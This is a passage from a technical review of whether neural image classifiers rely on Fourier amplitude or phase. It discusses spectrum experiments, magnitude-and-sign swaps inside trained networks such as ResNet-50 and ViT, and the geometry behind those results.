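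*From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) shows that using each example twice, with the right settings, makes any polynomial target learnable from a number of examples roughly proportional to N. According to *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026), repetition works because it effectively transforms the labels. The labels in the noise task take only two values, so transforming them adds nothing, and the gain may not carry over to that task. Rescaling w probably isn't what makes the task slow, because *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) proves a similar lower limit for ordinary gradient descent in problems with one hidden direction.

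### A shared spectrum speeds up learning

A requirement of N³ doesn't fit the cotton and lace experiment, where the network began to use phase soon after amplitude. Ricci and colleagues looked for the reason in the spectrum. Their theorem assumes all waves are equally strong, but in photographs amplitude falls roughly as 1/f.

They trained new networks on three versions of the cotton and lace patches, at sizes of 8, 16 and 32 pixels. The first version was intact. In the second, they set every amplitude to 1. In the third, they replaced each lace patch's amplitudes with those of a cotton patch, so the two classes had the same falling spectrum and could not be told apart by amplitude.

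Learning started much later with flat amplitudes than with intact patches. It started considerably earlier with shared amplitudes than with flat ones. Surprisingly, the shared spectrum made the phases easier to learn, even though neither it nor the flat spectrum contains any information about the label.

A ResNet-18 behaved the same way on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet pictures grouped into ten broad categories, such as dog, truck and fungus. Flattening the amplitudes delayed its learning even though convolutional networks are well suited to detecting edges. On CIFAR-100, the pattern held with both Adam and gradient descent with momentum. In the ImageNet test, all three versions of the pictures had the same mean and standard deviation, so the flattened ones were not simply fainter. The delay need not be permanent, since Tan and colleagues' phase-only network eventually classified most ordinary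 CIFAR-10 pictures correctly.

The texture comparison has a weakness. In the shared version, every lace patch was a swapped image and every cotton patch was intact, so the network could have learned partly by noticing that the phases and amplitudes of lace didn't belong together. On CIFAR-100, all the classes took the amplitudes of the first, which leaves only one class intact and makes that result more convincing. (For ImageNet, the paper describes the shared amplitudes in one place as an average and in another as those of the first class.)

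### How strong waves help

The theory suggests a fairly simple reason for the speed-up. Let λ be the variance of the altered wave, which is 1 in a flat spectrum. Ricci and colleagues proved that the average loss then becomes

L(w) = 1 − λ²·Q(α_u, α_v)·[a + b·(s² − 1)] + higher-order terms

Here Q contains the fourth-degree terms in the overlaps, s² is the variance of w·x, and a and b depend on the neuron's output function. At a random start, Q is about 1/N². If λ is about √N, the factor λ² raises the signal to about 1/N, which is the size a second-degree term would have.

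Ricci and colleagues describe this as a reduction of the information exponent from 4 to 2. But the overlaps still enter as fourth powers, so the gain comes from the factor multiplying them. The rough calculation gives a similar answer when λ is included. The overlap grows as λ⁴·α⁵/N, and the search takes about N³/(4λ⁴) examples, which is N/4 when λ = √N.

A strong wave has a large effect on the neuron's output, so its phase is easier to learn, whether or not its strength is related to the label. The formula also implies that a falling spectrum should help only with phases in the stronger waves. Phases in waves weaker than average should be harder to learn than in a flat spectrum. The experiments fit this if the broad waves in photographs carry most of the useful phase information, which seems likely for objects.

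The formula for the loss is proved, but the number of examples is not. For that step, Ricci and colleagues replace the smooth power law with a few strong waves and set the variance of all the others to 1. They then state two conjectures:

- If the variances of the strong waves stay bounded as N grows, a number of examples proportional to N is not enough to find any of them.
- If the altered wave has a variance of about √N and the other strong waves have variances between √N and N, the neuron finds all of them with about N examples times a logarithmic factor (quasi-linear growth).

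They calculated the average drift of the overlaps in both cases, but a proof would also need the random fluctuations around it. The ICML abstract uses the word "prove" for the speed-up, while the full paper presents it as a conjecture. An earlier theory, in *Fast Escape, Slow Convergence* (Braun, Loureiro and colleagues, 2026), also has a power-law spectrum, but its inputs are Gaussian and so have no higher-order structure.

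Simulations partly support the conjecture. When N was between 600 and 800 and only the altered wave was strong, the neuron learned that wave in far fewer than N² steps. In another simulation, with N = 300, six waves were strong and one of them was altered. The neuron had picked up the whole group by about 100,000 steps, but its loss began to fall only after about a million, as it dropped the five useless waves and kept the altered one. A million steps is still well below N³ (27 million). However, the quasi-linear estimate covers only the first stage, picking up the group, so it may understate how long the network takes to solve the task.

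The shared spectrum may also be only one of the reasons that networks learn phase quickly from photographs. An edge in a photograph lines up the phases of many waves, whereas the artificial task puts its signal in just one. *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* makes a related point about ImageNet, where the images are non-Gaussian enough to offset the algorithm's theoretical need for very many examples.

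### Whether the early preference lasts

Networks learn from amplitude first because gradient descent can pick up correlations between pairs of pixels long before it detects correlations among four. This plausibly explains why Chen and colleagues' assumption would hold early in training. It can't support the assumption for a finished network, since the cotton and lace network went on to use phase.

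Networks trained on photographs also rely on simple statistics early in training and less so later. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) edited pictures so that the values at each pixel were distributed as in another category, while the correlations between pixels stayed largely intact. A Pekinese edited to match goldfish gets reddish fur but is still plainly a dog. Between about 16 and 4,000 training steps, networks tended to assign such pictures to the new category. This effect was strongest at around 500 steps and then faded. Early in training, networks also did well on artificial pictures that matched only the averages and pairwise correlations of each category, even though a person can recognize nothing in the CIFAR-10 versions. The networks later got worse at these pictures.

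In other settings, a network's early preference can persist. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) proves that on one artificial dataset, a network with a single hidden layer relies only on a simple feature and hardly changes its weights for a more complex one. Whether the preference persists probably depends largely on whether the simple feature is enough to classify the training data. If amplitude classified every training picture correctly, little error would remain to push the network towards phase. Amplitude seems to fall well short of that on CIFAR-10, judging by how poorly Tan and colleagues' network did when it trained on the amplitude donor's labels.

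The amount of training data may matter too. Refinetti and colleagues found that a single neuron trained on few examples did no better with the real data than with a Gaussian imitation of it. A network with little data, or one whose training stops early, might therefore keep more of its reliance on amplitude. The order of learning can't show whether a fully trained network relies on amplitude or phase, so direct tests are more informative. In *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations*, for example, swaps inside four trained classifiers could make their answers follow the image that supplied the phase.

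## 2026: swapping magnitude and phase inside trained networks

A network's answer depends on its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. In June 2026 Alper Yıldırım published *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations*, which swaps magnitude and phase in these numbers rather than in the pictures. He ran two pictures through a trained classifier up to a chosen layer, combined the magnitudes of one picture's activations with the phases of the other's, and ran the result through the remaining layers.

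Chen and colleagues had supported their claim about convolutional networks with a few selected swaps. Yıldırım shuffled a test set of 5,000 pictures into pairs and kept the 2,488 pairs whose pictures came from different categories. Swapping magnitude and phase within each pair gives two hybrids, so he had 4,976 answers to score for each layer. He counted how many matched the phase donor, the magnitude donor or neither. With 100 categories, a random guess matches a given donor 1% of the time.

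### What stands in for phase

Activations need not be waves, so the swap needs a substitute for phase, which depends on the network. In a network whose activations are complex numbers, each activation has an angle, and the swap exchanges these angles. In ordinary networks, activations are real numbers. One filter's responses at every position form a grid called a feature map, and Yıldırım could take the Fourier transform of this grid and exchange its phases, as one does with a picture. He could also treat each activation separately. A real number's phase is 0° if it is positive and 180° if it is negative, so exchanging phases means exchanging signs.

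Suppose a layer has four activations, which are (3, −1, 2, −2) for picture A and (2, 6, −2, 1) for picture B. Taking each activation's magnitude from A and its sign from B gives (3, 1, −2, 2).

Yıldırım tested four networks. He trained two of them, PRISM2D and GFNet, on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 126,689 training pictures in 100 categories. Both mix information across the picture with learned Fourier filters, but PRISM2D has complex-valued activations and GFNet real-valued ones. For the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, he used public weights trained on all of ImageNet and restricted the answers to the same 100 categories. The last column of the table shows how often the answer matched the phase or sign donor by the last block of layers.

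| Network | Parameters | Accuracy on intact pictures | What the swap exchanges | Follows the donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 86 million | about 93% | Signs | 91% |
| ResNet-50 | 25 million | about 93% | Signs, before the final step of a block | 88% |
| PRISM2D | 7 million | about 78% | Complex angles | 76% |
| GFNet | 7 million | about 78% | Signs | 75% |

A network that can't recognise an intact picture will rarely identify it from a hybrid, so its accuracy on intact pictures is roughly the highest score to expect on hybrids. All four networks come within about five percentage points of that score.

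They reached this level at different depths. ViT followed the sign donor from its first block, and PRISM2D did so about 76% of the time by layer 2, where fewer than 1% of answers matched the magnitude donor. GFNet's rate rose more gradually, and exchanging the Fourier phases of its feature maps worked nearly as well as exchanging signs (72%). ResNet-50 stayed near chance until its last few blocks.

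The PRISM2D result is the least surprising, because most of the network's operations are designed to preserve phase. Its activation function, for example, can reduce a complex number's magnitude but never changes its phase. The design comes from a language network that Yıldırım and Yücedağ (2025) described in *Language as a Wave Phenomenon*. That network performed almost as well when they kept only the phases of its learned filters, but failed when they kept only the magnitudes.

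### The swap in the pixels

For comparison, Yıldırım also swapped the Fourier phases of the pictures themselves. PRISM2D and GFNet then chose the class of the picture that supplied the phase only about 14% of the time. He concludes that the networks build their phase code rather than take it directly from the pixels.

The debate about amplitude has lacked an experiment like this one, which counts answers over thousands of pairs chosen without regard to the outcome. But the paper doesn't report how many answers matched the amplitude donor. If 3% did, the phase share would be 82%, and these networks would mostly follow phase when they followed either donor. If 30% did, the phase share would be 32%, which would support Chen and colleagues' account, at least for these two networks, neither of which is a standard convolutional network.

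The 14% does show that PRISM2D and GFNet did not recognize the phase donor in most swapped pictures. But the phases may still have held enough information to identify it. Tan and colleagues trained their network on swapped pictures labeled by phase donor, while PRISM2D and GFNet were trained without any swapped pictures, which may explain their failures.

### Why ResNet-50 seemed to ignore signs

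Exchanging signs between the blocks of ResNet-50 had almost no effect when Yıldırım tried it. Each block ends in a ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. If the two lists above were the values before a ReLU, A would become (3, 0, 2, 0) and B would become (2, 6, 0, 1). Counting zero as positive, both lists now have the same signs, so exchanging signs leaves A unchanged.

So he moved the swap to just before the ReLU. There the hybrid is (3, 1, −2, 2), and the ReLU turns it into (3, 1, 0, 2), which is zero in the same place as B. The swap transfers B's pattern of active and inactive units, and in the late blocks this was enough to switch as many as 88% of answers to B.

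The ReLU also accounts for the largest difference between the networks. In another test, each picture kept its own signs or phases, but Yıldırım replaced its magnitudes with the batch average. Accuracy stayed above 90% for ViT and near 78% for PRISM2D and GFNet, but fell almost to chance for ResNet-50. After a ReLU, pictures with the same magnitudes and only positive signs have identical activations, so the network cannot tell them apart.

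After a ReLU, "magnitude" includes whether a unit is active at all. That may be the part that matters, so the swapping results don't show that ResNet-50 relies on the exact strength of each activation. *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (2014) reports an experiment that replaced each response of a convolutional network with 1 if it was positive and 0 otherwise, then passed these values to a linear classifier. Accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the on/off pattern contains nearly all the information needed for classification.

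One of the ResNet-50 results follows from how the network is built. After the last block, the network averages each feature map over all positions, and its final layer receives only these averages. Each average is the map's zero-frequency Fourier coefficient divided by the number of positions. Yıldırım exchanged only this coefficient in every map just before the averaging, which replaced the final layer's entire input with the donor's. So 93% of answers followed the donor, which necessarily matches the network's accuracy on intact pictures.

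It is also an odd result to cite as evidence for a phase code. A map without negative values has a zero-frequency coefficient with a phase of zero, so the exchange can only have transferred its amplitude. The final layer of ResNet-50 therefore classifies pictures entirely from Fourier amplitudes of feature maps. Yıldırım says the network carries identity in spatial structure at first and moves it into these averages at the end. That description fits his data better than the claim in his heading that phase decides the class in every architecture.

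### How close the hybrid is to its donor

The rule for swapped images applies to hybrids too: the cosine with the donor of the signs or angles equals the cosine between the two lists of magnitudes. If the activations are independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation σ, their average magnitude is σ√(2/π), so for signs

cos(hybrid, B) ≈ 2/π ≈ 0.64

cos(hybrid, A) ≈ 0

The hybrid of four activations comes very close to this, with cosines of 0.63 and exactly 0. For complex activations the first value is π/4, as it is for swapped pictures. For the second case, Lei (2026) gives an exact result in *A Geometric Analysis of Sign-Magnitude Asymmetry in a ReLU + RMSNorm Block*. If n Gaussian numbers keep their magnitudes but get random signs, the squared cosine with the original averages 3/(n + 2). For 256 numbers, the width of GFNet, the typical cosine is about 0.11, and it shrinks as n grows.

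A linear classifier scores each category by a weighted sum of the activations. If the two pictures' activations have the same overall size, the hybrid's score for each category is about 64% of B's score, plus almost none of A's and some noise. If the noise is small enough not to change the top category, the classifier will put the hybrid in B's category, even if it uses the exact size of every activation as much as the sign. So when a hybrid is classified as the picture that supplied its signs, that doesn't by itself show that the signs carry the picture's identity.

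The same geometry helps explain why some networks work with weights and activations that are all +1 or −1, such as the convolutional network studied in *The High-Dimensional Geometry of Binary Neural Networks* (Anderson and Berg, 2017). A long random vector lies about 37° from the vector of its signs, while two unrelated vectors are nearly 90° apart, so sums computed from the signs approximate the original ones. When Anderson and Berg shuffled the activations, the two kinds of sum agreed substantially less in the later layers, so the approximation also depends on the weights having adapted to the data.

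Yıldırım derives the rule for the cosine and measures values of 0.7 to 0.8, close to what the Gaussian model gives for unrelated activations. In real activations, unlike in the model, magnitudes are correlated between pictures, which raises the cosine, and a few activations are very large, which lowers it.

In one of his replies to the charge that the result is trivial, he argues that magnitudes remain specific to each picture. Their correlation between pictures rises with depth but stays near 0.6, whereas it would approach 1 if later layers gave every picture the same magnitudes. This rules out the simplest version of the charge, in which the hybrid is just a copy of B. It doesn't answer the geometric version, because a cosine of 0.64 arises even when the magnitudes of two pictures are uncorrelated.

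He also argues that the hybrid is still clearly different from B even though the network gives it B's label, and that the label is better evidence than the cosine. But to get B's label, the hybrid only has to be closer to B than to the other categories, and the swap achieves that.

The pixel experiment is a better reply, although Yıldırım uses it for another purpose. Swapped pictures are close to their phase donors by the same rule, yet PRISM2D and GFNet followed the donors only 14% of the time, so closeness alone is not enough to make a network follow the donor. But most of the variance in a photograph comes from a few broad waves, so a picture can have a high cosine with its donor and still have badly damaged edges. The variance in a hidden layer's activations may be spread more evenly, which would make the same cosine matter more there.

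ResNet-50's 88% success rate is also harder to explain by geometry than the other networks' results. In the Gaussian model, after the hybrid passes through the ReLU, its cosine with B is still 0.64, but its cosine with A rises to 0.5. The hybrid therefore leans much less towards B, the sign donor.

### The third picture and the average magnitudes

In another control, Yıldırım kept A's magnitudes and replaced B's phases or signs with those of a third picture, C. If the network uses the phases to identify the image, its prediction should change from B to C.

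| Network and layer | A with B: names B | A with C: names C | A with C: names B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM2D, layer 2 | 72.2% | 76.4% | 1.4% |
| PRISM2D, layer 9 | 75.9% | 84.3% | 2.7% |
| GFNet, layer 11 | 74.7% | 74.5% | 12.0% |

The answers changed, but this adds little to the original test, because a network that passed that test should pass this one too. The hybrid of A and C is an ordinary hybrid with a new donor, and it is close to C for the same reason that the first hybrid was close to B.

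In the last column, GFNet named B's category 12% of the time, nearly half of all the cases where it failed to name C. This is surprising because nothing in the hybrid of A and C comes from B, so B's category should turn up about as often as any other wrong answer. The choice of C might explain this, for example if C tended to come from a category similar to B's, but Yıldırım doesn't comment on the result. PRISM2D's 84.3% is also above its accuracy on intact pictures, so the pictures used as C may have been easier than average.

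The tests that remove information without adding any are more informative. When average magnitudes replaced the originals, three of the four networks kept nearly all their accuracy, while random phases reduced accuracy to about 2%. So these networks don't need the magnitudes of the particular picture, but they still need sensible ones, because the paper's introduction reports that setting every magnitude to 1 also reduced accuracy to chance.

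However, these two treatments change the activations by very different amounts. In the Gaussian model, activations with average magnitudes and their own signs have a cosine of about 0.80 with the originals, while activations with random signs have a cosine of about zero. A fair comparison would damage signs and magnitudes by the same amount. For instance, flipping 18% of B's signs leaves a cosine of 0.64 with B, the same as replacing all of B's magnitudes with A's. If the network recognised B less often after the flips than after the replacement, signs would matter more to recognition than their effect on the cosine explains. Yıldırım suggests a different control, with magnitudes resampled to match the original overlap, and leaves it for future work.

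### Random magnitudes and flipped signs

In October 2026, Göring, Zhang and colleagues came closest to a matched comparison in *The Sign Code*. They flipped a random 20% of the signs in every layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and accuracy fell to about 10%, which is chance. In a separate test, they replaced every magnitude in every layer with a random number but kept the original signs, and accuracy stayed between 93% and 95%. In the Gaussian model, the two treatments change a single layer's activations by about the same amount, giving cosines of 0.60 and 0.64 respectively with the original activations.

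This is weaker evidence for signs than it looks, because errors accumulate only in the sign test. There, a flipped sign changes the input to the next layer, which then makes errors of its own before the program flips another 20%. In the magnitude test, the program first records the signs for the intact picture and restores them at every layer. When all the magnitudes are random, the last hidden layer therefore contains the correct signs and new random magnitudes, whatever the earlier layers computed, so the 93% to 95% result in effect tests only the last layer. Göring and colleagues say they made the tests unequal on purpose, to isolate each component, and that the magnitude test doesn't show whether a network could recover its signs unaided.

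Simpler networks without the shortcut connections of a ResNet did worse with random magnitudes. On house numbers, their accuracy fell by 32 to 36 points with ReLU and two other common activation functions, but by only about 2 points with tanh, which treats positive and negative inputs symmetrically.

A separate experiment supports the weaker claim that the last layer's signs contain enough information to classify a picture. Göring and colleagues classified each test picture by finding the training pictures whose last-layer signs best matched its own. Across 540 networks, including vision transformers, this method was about as accurate as the networks themselves, provided the networks were wide and deep enough.

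Göring and colleagues count zero as negative, so in a ReLU network their "sign" records whether a unit is active. Yıldırım treats the same information as part of magnitude between the blocks of ResNet-50. Their findings are therefore compatible, even though Göring and colleagues say that a rectified network relies on signs and Yıldırım says that its signs carry no information unless they are measured before the ReLU.

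Lei does compare changes of equal size, but for random weights in a small theoretical network, not for activations. Rare sign flips disturb the direction of the output π/(π − 2), or about 2.75, times as much as a change that keeps the signs and makes every weight larger by the same amount. The second change mostly lengthens the output, and the network's normalisation step then removes the extra length. The factor is modest and depends on the kind of magnitude change used.

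### Hidden signs and the phases of a picture

Even if hidden layers encode identity entirely in signs, the network may not rely on the picture's Fourier phases. For example, a network could apply the slow-wave rule for the four-pixel rows by computing the slow wave's amplitude minus 2 in one hidden unit and answering "x" when the result is positive. The unit then holds 1.16 for x and −0.59 for y. Combining the magnitude from x with the sign from y gives −1.16, so the network answers "y". Its answer always matches the row that supplies the sign, even though the network uses only amplitude from the picture.

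The Fourier phases of a feature map have a closer connection to the picture. Suppose a map comes from a single linear filter applied to a grey picture, with the borders wrapped round. The filter multiplies each Fourier coefficient by a fixed complex number K, so the first picture's map has coefficients K·A₁·e^(iP₁). Replacing the phases of this map with those of the second picture's map gives

|K|·A₁·e^(i(P₂ + κ)) = K·A₁·e^(iP₂)

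where κ is the angle of K. The right-hand side is the map of the ordinary swapped picture. At this stage, then, a swap in the network and a swap in the pixels are the same thing, and any difference between them must arise later, from steps such as the ReLU or from combining several channels.

When phases were swapped between feature maps near block 2, ResNet-50's answer matched the picture that supplied the phases in about 70% of cases. The effect declined in later blocks. This is the paper's most informative result about convolutional networks and spatial structure. The swap keeps the average strength of each filter's response from the magnitude donor and takes the arrangement of the responses from the other picture. If later layers used only the average strengths, as a pure texture detector might, the answers should have matched the magnitude donor. But several ReLUs come before block 2,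 so the phases of these maps differ from those of the picture, and the result doesn't show how ResNet-50 would classify a swapped photograph.

Yıldırım proposes that texture-biased convolutional networks and more shape-biased transformers differ in how early, and in what form, they encode image identity in phase. He describes the link as clean for the Fourier phases of feature maps but only a loose analogy for signs. The ViT result rests mainly on signs, so the transformer side of the comparison depends on that analogy. The Fourier swap in ViT also left out the class token, the only token used for the model's prediction. By the late layers, that token already contains the information needed for the prediction, so the drop in the swap's effect there is weak evidence about phase.

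Some networks take complex numbers as input, so phase is part of the data. *Perturbing the Phase* (2026) tested adversarial attacks on such data and found that attacks on phase alone lowered performance more than equally strong attacks on phase and magnitude together, in both complex-valued and real-valued networks. Changing only phase is one option in a combined attack, so the best combined attack should do at least as much damage at the same strength. If the tested attack did less, either the two measures of strength are not equivalent or the search for the combined attack missed better perturbations.
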